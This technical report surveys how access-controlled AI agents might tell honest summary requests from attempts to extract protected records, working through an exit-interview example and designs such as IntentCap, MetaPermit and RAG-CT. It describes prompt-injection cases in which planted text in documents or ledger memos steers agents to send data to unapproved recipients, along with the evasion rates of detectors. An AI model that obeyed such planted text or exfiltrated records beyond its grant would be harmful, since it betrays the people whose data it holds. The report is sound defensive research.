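# Telling a summary request from an attempt to extract raw data in access-controlled AI agents

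## The problem: one request, two possible aims

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, databases or email, on someone's behalf. Organisations connect agents to confidential records (contracts, patient notes, personnel files), and staff then ask the agent about the files, often requesting a summary, instead of reading them. Most people who ask for a summary want one, but some want the records themselves and ask because the agent can open files that they cannot, or can get through thousands of files faster than they could. The system has to help the first group without helping the second, even though their requests may be worded almost identically.

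In this report, the requester is the person whose request the agent is answering. Raw data means the protected records, or any output from which a reader could recover the records' wording or individual facts. Extraction means getting raw data out of a system through its answers.

Many agents reach their records through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages fetched from a document store. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in such systems, divides the process into three stages. First, the system cuts the documents into short passages, called chunks, and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning near one another. Second, it converts the requester's question in the same way and fetches the closest few chunks. Third, it puts those chunks into the model's prompt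 with the question, and the model writes an answer. The chunks' original wording is therefore in the prompt before the model starts writing, whatever the requester asked for.

Access control is the set of rules and checks that determine who may read or do what. The *access control* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as the process of "granting or denying specific requests" to obtain and use information. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) reduce sixty years of the field to one question: "May this subject perform this operation on this object, under these conditions?" The subject is a person or program, the operation is an action such as reading, writing or deleting, and the object is a file or table.

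### Two hundred exit interviews

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that answers questions about its 200 exit interviews. An analyst at the company is allowed to learn the themes (pay, managers, workload) but not what any individual said.

The arrangement is ordinary. The NSW Public Service Commission's *Exit interviews*, guidance for Australian state agencies, suggests aggregating reports at division or organisation level to maintain confidentiality, which it lists among the factors that affect how many leavers respond. AIHR's *Exit Interview Theme Analyzer*, a ready-made template for a workplace assistant, turns interview notes into themes and allows evidence only as short paraphrases. It relies on the user to remove names, identifying job titles and highly specific stories before the analysis starts. The analyst in the example cannot do that because they are not supposed to see the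 notes.

A human archivist would answer the request "summarise why people left sales this year" but stop at "summarise every interview, keeping each person's wording". The second amounts to a request for the transcripts, even though it uses the word "summarise".

The analyst may have an innocent reason for the second request, such as wanting quotations for a slide or preferring to sort the answers by hand, and may not know what the company promised the people who left. The first request can also do harm. If only two people left sales this year, a good summary of their reasons is close to a report on those two people. What a request asks for is only indirect evidence of why the requester wants it, and vice versa. What the requester is trying to achieve, as far as the system can infer it, is called task intent.

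### Why the permission check treats both requests alike

The classical question can't separate the two requests, because both have the same subject, the same objects (the interview files) and the same operation (read). The sales question might touch fewer files, and a rule could detect that, but the difference disappears if someone asks for each *sales* interview with its wording kept. The requests differ after the read, when the model decides how much of the text to pass on.

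The outcome depends on whose permissions the assistant uses. If it runs with the analyst's permissions, and the analyst isn't allowed to open the interviews, both requests fail and the assistant is useless. If the company gives the analyst read access to make the assistant work, both requests succeed, but the analyst could then open the files without the assistant. The remaining option is to give the assistant permissions that the analyst lacks and trust it to withhold some of what it reads. Only this option gives the company what it wants, but once the assistant has opened the files, the permission check can't control what it passes on to the analyst.

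Deployed products tend to avoid this problem. Microsoft separates the right to view an encrypted file from the right to extract (copy) its contents. Its Copilot assistant will summarise the file for a user who holds both rights, but a user who can only view it gets a link and has to open and read the file. According to Microsoft, administrators can also set a policy that stops Copilot from summarising files labelled "Highly Confidential" at all, though it can still link to them. In both settings the permission layer treats summarising as a kind of copying. That is a reasonable default, since a summary can reveal much of its source. The exit interviews need the opposite, because the analyst should get the summary but not the link.

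Restrictions that travel with the data run into the same difficulty. Wei and Xiong trace the idea to the mandatory policies of the 1970s, under which information keeps its classification as it moves, and they credit it with stopping an agent from "laundering a confidential document through a summarization tool". If the theme report inherits the restrictions on the interviews, the analyst cannot read it, but if it inherits none, the assistant can use it to disclose the contents of all 200 transcripts. A person or program has to examine the particular report and judge whether it is safe to release.

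An obvious fix is to add purpose to the check, which works when the system knows the requester's purpose. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces this idea back to Hippocratic databases, which tag data with its allowed purposes at collection and filter queries against those tags. But a requester who wants the transcripts can name an approved purpose as easily as anyone else.

Courts have faced the same problem. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used valid credentials on his patrol-car computer to look up a licence plate for a man who had offered him around $5,000. His department allowed such searches only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court found that he had plainly flouted that policy but had not broken the federal computer-crime statute. It read the statute as a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either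 may enter a given part of the system or may not. Under the government's proposed test, an employee might lawfully open a folder in the morning to prepare for a meeting, but break the law by opening it that afternoon to help with a job application to a competitor. The ruling interpreted only that statute and does not stop an employer from forbidding the afternoon visit. But the database could not enforce such a rule, because it received the same valid login and permitted search from Van Buren as it would have from an honest officer.

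### What the owner wants to protect

"Do not leak the interviews" can mean at least three things, and a system that enforces one may not enforce the others.

The owner may care about wording, as a publisher with novels in a document store would. For this owner, a paraphrase is mostly fine. Similarly, the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §102. Subject matter of copyright* (1990) covers works fixed in a tangible medium but excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system" the work describes.

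The owner may instead care about the knowledge in the documents. Paraphrasing a manufacturer's secret process reveals it just as quoting the document would. The definition of a trade secret in the U.S. Code (2021) accordingly covers business and technical information of all types, tangible or intangible, "whether or how stored".

The owner may instead want to protect facts about individuals, such as who was ill or who complained about whom. In that case, the wording and the general lessons may both be harmless, but a single clause in an otherwise bland summary can reveal one of these facts.

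Research papers are often vague about which of these they address. Bodea and colleagues distinguish private information, such as a medical history, from confidential information, such as a company's internal projects, but then treat the two together. They also note that few of the works they reviewed state explicitly which form of leakage they guard against. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, measure leakage more carefully. They score both word overlap and similarity of meaning, because a word count can miss a faithful paraphrase and a meaning score can miss verbatim copying. Their test collections also cover much of the range, with medical questions and answers, Enron's corporate emails, the text of *Harry Potter* and encyclopedia entries about Pokémon. Neither score isolates the third target,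 because a summary could score low on both and still mention the one leaver who was going through a divorce.

In the exit-interview case, the company is happy to release knowledge, at least as themes, but it has promised to protect facts about individuals. Wording matters mainly because colleagues recognise each other's turns of phrase, which could reveal those facts.

Removing names from interviews does not guarantee anonymity. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) used ordinary language models with web search on 24 interviews with scientists from a public, anonymised dataset. Li linked six of them to specific scientific works, in some cases identifying the interviewee. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interviews around real people with a public presence, so that they could check each guess against a known answer. They masked the named entities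 in a sample of transcripts that at least one model could already identify, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them.

That figure describes people who are easy to find online, so it isn't a rate for staff in general. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews in the public dataset and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. But an analyst inside the company doesn't need web search, because knowing who covered the northern region and left in March may be enough to identify someone.

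Summaries requested in good faith can also expose private data. Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, tested six models on material that included medical and legal documents. The models' summaries frequently contained personal identifiers, far more often than summaries people had written with privacy in mind. Those models are now old, and the rates may well have fallen. Even if they have, a legitimate summary may include quotations. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) describes a company exercise that turned more than 13,000 comments into 70 summaries, each with three themes and one verbatim comment per theme, for a total of 210 intended quotations. *CanaryBench* (2026), which concerns published summaries of groups of chatbot conversations, warns that identifying strings get through especially when summaries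 are quote-like, and that small groups carry a risk of their own. So whether an answer contains someone's exact words is not enough to tell a summary request from an attempt to extract raw data.

### A dishonest requester, or a misled agent

There are two ways for the interviews to get out that a defender should keep apart, because they leave different evidence.

In one case, the requester wants the raw data. The analyst may be curious about what a former colleague said about their manager, or someone else may have taken over the analyst's account. The agent does what the requester asks, and the evidence is in the wording and number of the requests and in how the answers fit together.

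In the other case, the requester is honest but the agent has been misled. The analyst asks why people left sales, and one of the files contains text that the model obeys as a command. This is called hidden instructions, or indirect prompt injection. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give a mild example in which an assistant is preparing a report for an approved recipient, and a document it retrieves asks it to copy in somebody else. The assistant may use facts from the document, but the document has no authority to add a recipient. Zhou and Zhang also stress that each step needs its own permission, and that the right to read a document need not include the right to send it. If the agent sends the report to the extra recipient anyway, this is exfiltration, the broader term for moving protected data to someone not entitled to it, whether through an answer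 or any other channel.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has its own authority or a user's and someone else steers it into misusing that authority. Wei and Xiong see this old problem returning on a larger scale with agents, because an agent chooses its actions by generating text, and outside text can influence that choice. Inferring the analyst's intent would not prevent the misuse, since a system could correctly find the analyst's motives good and the interviews would still be sent outside the organization.

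### The Agent Access Control proposal

In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose Agent Access Control, a design that takes the intent behind a request into account. Before the agent answers, a reasoning engine would evaluate the requester's identity and relationship to the agent, the scenario (such as a board meeting or a private chat), the task intent, and the legal, ethical and cultural norms that apply. To evaluate task intent, the engine would have to distinguish a legitimate request for a summary from a "malicious attempt to exfiltrate raw data". It would then shape the answer, for instance by redacting names or giving less detail, whereas an older system could only allow or deny the request.

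They want this engine to be separate from the agent's main model. That model reads untrusted text and can be manipulated, so they argue that it should not also manage its own security. They sketch a small component with a neural part that interprets social context and a symbolic part that applies rules an auditor can check.

In the paper's worked example, Alice, a senior manager, asks the agent to summarise a quarterly financial report for the board meeting. The engine confirms her clearance, identifies a formal business context and allows a detailed summary with specific figures and client information. Bob, a junior analyst, makes the same request. The engine classifies his intent as legitimate but determines that his role does not require all the sensitive data. He gets an overview that omits the sensitive figures, masks client names and describes the company's strategy only in general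 terms.

It is a sensible outcome, but intent does no work in producing it. A two-line rule that looked up each person's role would treat Alice and Bob the same way. To see whether intent adds anything, one would have to hold the role fixed and vary the aim:

| Requester | Access | Intent | Outcome in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | High | No explicit finding | Detailed summary |
| Bob | Limited | Legitimate | Overview, client names masked |
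| A manager with Alice's clearance who wants the client list for a competitor | High | Illegitimate | Not covered |
| An analyst in Bob's role who is after the hidden figures | Limited | Illegitimate | Not covered |

The third row is hard because that manager would also mention the board meeting and would have the same clearance and business setting as Alice. Li and colleagues would let the engine use interaction history and a trust score, which might help, but they do not explain how to compute the score or what in the history should count against someone. The fourth row is easier because a dishonest analyst's role would restrict the answer, as Bob's does, and so limit what one request could reveal even if the engine inferred the motive incorrectly.

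*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* is openly a position paper. It contains no procedure for inferring intent and no experiment, so it reports no error rate. Li and colleagues list policy languages that can express degrees of permission, and benchmarks with multi-turn conversations and social engineering, as future work. The paper is good evidence that researchers want systems to make this distinction, but no evidence that a system can do so.

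Some later work uses the same phrase for something more tractable. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) presents IntentCap, a system that grants an agent short-lived permissions for the task at hand. A language model drafts each grant from four sources (the user's intent, workflow instructions, tool descriptions and the runtime environment), and a deterministic checker validates it before any action takes effect. Task intent here means what the agent is trying to do and how, not whether the user is honest. If the analyst asked such a system for everyone's exact words, the result would depend on what the other three sources permit, whatever the analyst's motives.

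## Fixing what the requester may see before guessing what they want

If the company's assistant released exit interviews to anyone who gave a good reason, an analyst could get them just by falsely claiming to need them for the annual retention review.

The remedy is to first set the most this requester could receive, using rules that do not depend on the conversation. The system may then use the intent it infers to release less, but never more. If G is everything the fixed rules allow the requester and I is what the inferred intent would justify, the requester gets the overlap, G ∩ I, which lies inside G however wrong I is. Someone who completely fools the intent check gets all of G, which the company had already accepted. If the system instead released anything in either set, the same lie would get them the transcripts.

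Fixing what the requester may see before guessing what they want makes even a mediocre intent check worth having. If the check wrongly flags an honest analyst, the analyst loses some detail, and a dishonest analyst who passes it leaves the company no worse off than having no check.

In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock accepts inferred intent as one signal of risk but points out that an attacker can shape it through the same text the system reads. Silverlock concludes that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Google Cloud recommends similar layers for agents in general. A policy engine checks each action against predefined rules before it runs, and the model's own reasoning provides a second layer.

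All of this depends on getting G right, and there are several ways to set it.

### Filtering by the requester's own rights

The simplest choice is to reuse the requester's existing permissions. The retrieval system drops every document the requester could not open before passing chunks to the model. The model never receives those documents, so no wording of the request can extract them. Microsoft 365 Copilot follows this principle and draws only on company data that the user has permission to view.

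Those rights are often much too broad. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, describes employees whose access has grown well beyond what their employers intended, because of company-wide sites, public links and old group memberships that nobody has checked. Finding the sensitive files used to take hours of searching, which put most people off. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a startup that sells agent monitoring, told John that agents "don't get frustrated or tired" and that the firm had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Bargury has a commercial interest in the problem and gave no numbers, but his explanation is plausible.

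A filter can also fail because of a bug, as Copilot's did in early 2026. Companies can set a data-loss-prevention rule that keeps Copilot from processing emails and documents labelled "Confidential". According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails anyway. In an advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders appeared unaffected, and by 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix. When Office365ITPros tested the repaired rule with a labelled email about an invented project, Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content.

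"Copilot leaked confidential emails" overstates a real incident. The folders were the users' own, and CPO Magazine reports Microsoft's position that the summaries reached nobody who lacked access to the messages. So this was not a colleague extracting someone else's data. Inferring intent would not have prevented it, because the company had written the right rule but the software did not apply it everywhere.

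In their November 2026 survey of access control for agents, Zhou and Zhang write that, to avoid such gaps, an implementation must allow only effects that the approved policy permits. In their example, a user approves sending one summary to one person, but the system turns this approval into a credential that means only "may send mail". The mail service validates the credential correctly and will then deliver anything to anyone. The same mistake could happen with the exit interviews if "the analyst may have the themes" becomes "the assistant may read the interview folder", which drops the limit on what the assistant may pass on.

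Filtering gets harder when several people share one agent. In a team channel, the agent might summarise a thread for one member using a source that only that member may read, and another member might then ask about the same thread. Silverlock notes that reusing the first member's stored answer for the second would be an authorisation bug, though it looks like a harmless way to save time. A company can keep each person's work separate or limit the agent to what everyone in the channel may see, but both options make a shared agent less useful. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build a complete solution.

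### Returning only aggregates

Filtering by rights gives the exit-interview analyst nothing, since the analyst isn't allowed to open any of the files. The company can instead create something the analyst may see in full, such as a table of themes and counts by department and quarter. G then contains the table and none of the transcripts. A scheduled job reads the 200 interviews and fills in the table, and the analyst's assistant can query only the table. A model may still read every transcript, but no requester can influence its instructions.

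Silverlock describes a similar design for a finance team. Each night an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and prepares a summary for a messaging channel. The agent has no general permission to post. It produces a structured result, which a trusted component checks against a fixed format and then posts to one fixed channel. The format has a size limit and allows only a reconciliation status and numeric totals, with no free text.

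In Silverlock's example, somebody has planted an instruction in a ledger memo to attach the full account history to a support case. The task initially lets the agent contact support. But when the agent collects the processor's report, the system classifies the report as protected and closes the support route before releasing the report to the model. The agent therefore fails when it tries to follow the planted instruction. Silverlock calls this a trust ratchet because once the agent has touched protected data, the task loses capabilities and cannot regain them.

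The weak point is the output format, as Silverlock acknowledges. If the theme table had a column for "other comments", that column could leak the transcripts a sentence at a time. The company would also need a minimum group size, so that no row described only the two people who left sales. And the analyst can no longer ask a question the table's designer did not foresee, such as whether the people who complained about workload also complained about a particular piece of software. For that, someone would have to run a new analysis, or the company would have to let the assistant read the transcripts again.

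### Deriving permissions from the task

An analyst may have access to a whole HR drive but need only this year's interviews from sales. Permissions limited to what the task requires can remove the excess access.

The idea predates agents. Task-based authorisation, developed in the 1990s for office workflows, activates a permission when a step of the work begins and withdraws it when the step ends, so a clerk can approve an invoice only while it is awaiting approval. Purpose-based access control followed in the 2000s. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) describes it as tagging data with its intended use, much like Hippocratic databases. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes a 2005 version in which purposes form a hierarchy and each user is authorised for particular ones. Later researchers tied purposes to workflows,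 or used planning models to work out whether a sequence of actions fitted a purpose.

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) identifies a gap in the versions that rely on roles. They grant access when the purpose attached to a person's role matches the purpose attached to the data, but the person can then use the data for something else. Van Buren's licence-plate search would have passed such a check. The paper also discusses a method that flags a request as a possible violation if it looks unlike earlier requests made for the purpose the requester claims, so the claim can count against the requester without granting access.

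Users usually give an agent its task in a sentence, which rarely contains enough information to set a tight permission. *Pincer* (2026), which proposes a separate "digital twin" to authorise what an agent accesses, gives the example "Summarize my tax documents". If the twin sees only trusted material, meaning the user's prompts and the permissions the user has granted before, that material doesn't show where the tax documents are or which files such a task normally needs. Narrowing the permission to those files requires more context, some of which comes from places where an attacker could have written it.

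The permissions an agent needs also depend on the plan it chooses. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing the same report. One processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. A tool that calculated the minimum permissions for the second plan would classify all of that plan's permissions as necessary, although the report could be prepared without them. They therefore suggest that an agent first look for an adequate plan π whose required permissions, A(π), are already within the current grant G, and propose expanding the grant only if it finds none. For the question about sales, the agent would try the theme table before anyone considers opening the transcripts.

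Another approach is to predict what a person would permit. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share in a range of scenarios. They built a predictor that combined a language model, shown the person's earlier decisions, with the choices of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, 94.4% when they counted only its confident predictions, and 66.9% when it had no history for the person. That may be accurate enough to spare people some permission prompts about their own data, but it is a poor basis for opening someone else's records, because about one prediction in seven is wrong and the request does not come from the people who gave the exit interviews.

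### IntentCap: who may fill in which part of a permission

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (September 2026) presents IntentCap, a system that builds the narrowing rule into the structure of each permission. In its main example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two chosen PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue (a ticket for tracking work) in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in a PDF names a different repository. A list of permitted tools would not stop the agent from opening the issue there, since the agent is using the right tool and the attacker's repository looks legitimate. The same failure can occur without an attacker if the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

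IntentCap treats each permission, which it calls a lease, as a form with named fields. Each field accepts values from only one kind of source.

| Source | What it may supply | In the PDF task |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, selected objects, destinations, approvals | The two files and the repository's name |
| Workflow instructions | The scope of the procedure | Extract, save, report |
| Tool descriptions | How to call the tool, and the scope of its credentials | The parameters for opening an issue |
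| Runtime environment | Observed values | The contents of the tables |

The system then handles a request in this order:

1. A labeller tags each input according to where it came from. The user's messages count as user intent and tool responses count as runtime environment. A document that the user pastes into a message is ambiguous, so the prototype does not let it fill any field that carries authority.
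2. An issuer works out the most that the user has authorised, using the structured parts of the request: selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals.
3. A language model, called the compiler, drafts a lease for the next action.
4. A deterministic checker confirms that every field came from its proper source and that the lease stays within the user's authority. The draft must point to the words in the user's request from which it copied the repository's name. The planted name appears nowhere in that request, so the checker refuses the call before it runs.
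5. The agent uses the lease and it expires. If the agent delegates part of the work, the subtask gets a narrower lease than its parent.

The compiler reads untrusted text, so the designers assume that an attacker may control it completely and allow leases only to shrink. The compiler may choose fewer destinations or a smaller budget than the user allowed, but the checker rejects any draft that adds a destination or extends an approval. A hijacked compiler could make the agent less useful or put nonsense into the body of the issue, but it could not send the issue elsewhere. If leases could grow, the checker would have to decide whether the growth was justified, based on text that the attacker might have written.

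The researchers replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. It covered all 3,813 harmless reference actions in another test and passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable correctness checks. When all four sources were merged into one trusted context, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, or 94%. Merging only two sources let through 43% to 50%, depending on the pair. The checker would therefore achieve little without the separation of sources.

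Replaying recorded events does not show how often an attacker would succeed against a live agent. The researchers leave that to future work, along with the system's speed and attacks designed to fool the labeller or the compiler.

A further limit for the exit interviews is that IntentCap assumes the attacker does not control the user's selections. An analyst who selects all 200 interviews and asks for the text has filled in the user's fields as intended, so the company must restrict what the analyst can select.

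### MetaPermit: a model describes, fixed rules decide

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, September 2026) lets a model interpret the request but not make the final decision. Before each tool call, the model answers five questions, each by choosing from a short list of values.

| Question | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Is the user asking for an action? | True, false |
| Is the goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
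| Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk, low risk |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| Does the request justify the details of the call, such as the recipient? | Aligned, misaligned |

The system then checks the five values against a fixed, ordered list of rules. The first rule that matches decides the outcome, and the system denies anything that matches no rule. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to refund an overpayment of $1,500. The transaction history contains a note in which an attacker poses as the user and asks for the money. The transfer tool serves the user's goal, but the attacker's account is not in the request, so the last attribute is marked misaligned and a rule denies the call. The agent receives the reason and tries again with the right recipient. Planted text cannot affect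 the answers about action and clarity, because the model derives those from the user's request alone.

Ma and colleagues compared this with the obvious alternative, in which the same model gets the same information and simply answers allow or deny. They ran both versions on matched samples of tasks under attack:

| Model | Measure | MetaPermit | Direct allow/deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Attacks that succeeded | 0.20% | 0.61% |
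| MiniMax-M2.7 | User tasks completed | 45.66% | 41.96% |
| Qwen3-235B | Attacks that succeeded | 0.00% | 0.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | User tasks completed | 29.25% | 12.75% |

MetaPermit improves security only slightly, because the direct version already stopped nearly every attack. It improves useful work more, at least on Qwen3-235B, where the agent completed more than twice as many tasks.

In another test, MiniMax-M2.7 processed 50 authorisation queries 20 times each, with identical inputs. The direct version gave the same verdict in all 20 runs for 32% of the queries, and MetaPermit did so for 42%. The model's five answers stayed identical for only 6%, so the rules sometimes produced the same verdict from different answers. Still, for 58% of the queries, MetaPermit sometimes allowed and sometimes denied the same call. A requester who was refused might succeed by asking again, which is another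 reason to set a fixed limit on what the requester may see.

The main evaluation covered 7,545 attack cases. Without a defence, attacks on the Qwen3-235B agent succeeded 26.49% of the time, and with MetaPermit none did. On MiniMax-M2.7, the rate fell from 2.85% to 0.08%, or six cases. Ma and colleagues examined all six and found that the agent had not executed a malicious call in any of them. MetaPermit also reduced the share of tasks completed, from about 62% to 50% on Qwen3-235B and from 63% to 54% on MiniMax-M2.7, with most of the loss in open-ended tasks. On the shopping tasks, the Qwen3-235B agent's completion rate fell from 45% to 9%.

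In a harsher test, researchers gave 95 malicious calls directly to the model that answers the questions, along with text that revealed the rules and the answers that would secure approval. The text lowered the model's risk rating in 16.8% of cases, but the rules still denied all 95 calls because they clearly did not match what the user had asked for.

That strength does not carry over to a dishonest requester. Here too, the experiments assume an honest user and an attacker who writes to the agent through documents and tool results. An analyst who asks for every transcript has clearly requested an action, and a call that opens the transcripts matches that request perfectly. Only the risk attribute would raise concern. In the reasoning from which Ma and colleagues derived their attributes, high risk blocks a request whose goal is ambiguous, but a request with a completely clear goal may proceed,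 so being clear helps the analyst.

A company could repair the design by adding a question about whether the requester wants themes or individual wording, and a rule that denies requests for individual wording. The model might answer the question wrongly, and the fixed rules could not detect the error, but a wrong answer could not give the analyst rights that the company had withheld.

### Whether context can grant anything

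Li and colleagues give the agent's judgement a larger role. Their Agent Access Control proposal would weigh task intent in each decision, and they describe access control as "an intrinsic cognitive capability of the agent itself" rather than an external gate. They insist on a dedicated reasoning engine but also consider building the access logic into the agent, for instance through fine-tuning. They argue that only this integration would be fast and perceptive enough for real-time use. The approach is attractive because fixed rules work only for situations that somebody foresaw. Roles shift during a conversation, and the appropriate level of detail can depend on things that no permission table records.

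Zhou and Zhang hold that context may inform a decision without granting authority. They distinguish between resolving a choice within an existing grant of authority and expanding that grant. For example, a trusted directory can show who an approved recipient is, but adding another recipient requires approval from someone entitled to give it. Li and colleagues' proposal leaves this distinction unclear, though Zhou and Zhang do not argue against it directly and mention the paper only briefly, as a vision of contextual information release.

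This requirement still applies when the form of an answer is restricted. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow in which a source may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft has approval for external release. The answer carries almost no information, but it can cause confidential data to leave the organisation, so the source needs the authority to approve the release. Likewise, an intent classifier that labels requests "legitimate" or "malicious" outputs only one word, but it needs the authority to release a transcript, which nobody has given it.

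How far the two positions conflict depends on how one reads Li and colleagues' example of a senior manager who gets a detailed financial summary for a board meeting. If the manager's clearance already covered the details, and the engine used the board meeting only to confirm that they were appropriate, then context narrowed the permission and Zhou and Zhang could agree. If mentioning the meeting helped the manager get the details, the phrase "for the board meeting" would work as a password that anyone could learn. Li and colleagues do not say which reading is correct, but agents should be built to work the first way.

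Emergencies are hard to handle under a strict rule. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* notes that some hospitals let physicians open any record, to avoid refusing access when time is critical. To allow this, a system that uses intent only to narrow access would have to include every record in G from the start and then rely on flagging odd requests, which would weaken patients' privacy.

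The alternative is to let permissions grow, but only when someone with authority approves. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan for access control, which partly follows this approach. Static policies set a baseline, and a reasoning engine above them can allow an action, deny it or issue a challenge. Each person's "access bubble" is meant to grow or shrink with their current needs. Whether that is safe depends on what makes the bubble grow. One challenge asks the requester to explain why they need a file, and a model could compare the explanation with the file's contents. But anyone who can guess what the file contains can write a fitting explanation. Another challenge asks the document's owner for approval, so any new access comes from someone with the authority to grant it.

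Silverlock is stricter and never lets a running task gain permissions, so broader access requires a newly authorised task. Zhou and Zhang would also let an organisation approve some adaptation in advance, such as letting an agent follow instructions in a manager's task list within a bounded set of actions. Under any of these arrangements, an analyst who needs quotations for a slide has to ask whoever is responsible for the promise made to the leavers, even if the assistant finds the slide a convincing reason for access.

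## Reading a single request for signs of extraction

Suppose the company lets its assistant read all 200 exit interviews and relies on it to withhold some of what it reads. The fixed rules might let every analyst see the themes and an occasional short quotation, but the assistant would still have to judge each request, starting with the request itself.

A feature of a request is evidence of extraction only if it is more common in extraction requests than in honest ones. Someone trying to extract transcripts will nearly always ask for detail, but so will an honest person looking into a complaint, which makes asking for detail weak evidence. The table pairs each common sign with an honest request that also shows it.

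| Sign | In an extraction request | Honest request with the same sign | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Copy, list or export the records | A lawyer wants one clause copied out to check a definition | A lot, if the requester is entitled only to summaries |
| Exact wording or identifiers | Sentences unchanged, names, staff numbers | A payroll clerk needs staff numbers | A lot against a careless requester, little against a careful one |
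| Level of detail | More than the task seems to need | An investigator needs the exact order of events | Little on its own |
| Number of records | One person's record, or every record in turn | A manager prepares to renew one contract | Some, if the system knows how many records such a task needs |
| Output format | One row or one file per record | An analyst wants a spreadsheet to draw a chart | Some, and more if each row describes a person |
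| Fit with role | Outside the requester's job or the agent's purpose | Someone covers for a colleague on leave | Some, though it also catches honest mistakes |
| Stated purpose | An approved purpose | Nearly every honest request | Almost nothing, unless it clashes with the rest of the request |
| Destination | A private address or an unknown service | A finance team sends figures to a new auditor | A lot, if the company keeps a list of approved recipients |

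The operation and the demand for exact wording are the easiest signs to read, because the requester usually has to state them. The level of detail is harder to judge, because specialists also write detailed requests for legitimate work. *Let Them Steal* (2026) gives a rough idea of the overlap. Its medical test scored users over 50 queries and raised an alarm at 0.60. Simulated researchers who sent long technical queries scored 0.53 at their 95th percentile, compared with 0.48 for ordinary honest queries and an average of 0.86 for an extraction attacker. The researchers set off no alarms.

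### How many records a request reaches

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, built a detector around the number of records. Their idea is that an honest question usually matches several records about equally well, while an attempt to get somebody's phone number matches one record much better than the rest. The detector checks each query in five steps:

1. It fetches the k closest records (three in the experiments) with their similarity scores.
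2. It converts the scores into shares p₁ to pₖ that add up to 1.
3. It computes the entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and divides it by log k. The result, H, is 1 when the shares are equal and falls towards 0 as one record takes over.
4. It takes the gap between the best and second-best scores and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. This is the margin, M.
5. It combines the two as A = α(1 − H) + βM, where α and β are weights, and refuses the query if A reaches a threshold, by default 0.5.

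Four attacks on a collection of patient-doctor conversations obtained at least one piece of personal information with 69% to 93% of their queries when the system had no defense. With the detector, the two simpler attacks never succeeded, and the two that adapt their queries succeeded 3% to 8% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues do not report a false positive rate, the share of honest requests that a check wrongly flags. This is a serious gap because many honest requests concern a single record, as when a doctor asks what a particular patient takes for blood pressure.

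The detector would also probably miss the request to summarise every interview while keeping each person's wording, because that request matches all the interviews about equally. The same record count can therefore come from a summary or an extraction. For the exit interviews, a more useful number is how many people each statement in the answer draws on. An answer that uses thirty records is fairly safe if it reports a theme drawn from thirty people, but not if it lists thirty entries about one person each.

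### Role, purpose and destination

Whether a request is appropriate depends on the agent as well as the person asking. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) point out that a security agent may properly analyse a message containing an attack, while a travel-planning agent should not act on the same message. They had a model turn the organisation's policies, the agent's role description and its configuration into a structured profile of the agent's purpose, tasks, tools, data limits and prohibited behaviour. If these sources conflict, the organisation's policies take priority, then the role description, then the configuration. They leave the user's stated aim out of the profile because it may be false.

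They then had a classifier sort 887 requests to 35 invented agents into four classes:

- benign;
- out of scope, meaning a request without hostile intent for something the agent is not there to do;
- abusive, meaning a deliberate attempt to put the agent to another use;
- malicious, meaning an explicit attack, which includes extraction.

They scored the classifier by F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most members of a class and is usually right when it assigns something to that class.

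| What the classifier received | Average F1 | Out-of-scope F1 | Malicious F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request and its context | 43% | 2% | 41% |
| The same, plus raw policies and configuration | 45% | 8% | 50% |
| The request and its context, plus the profile | 79% | 76% | 72% |

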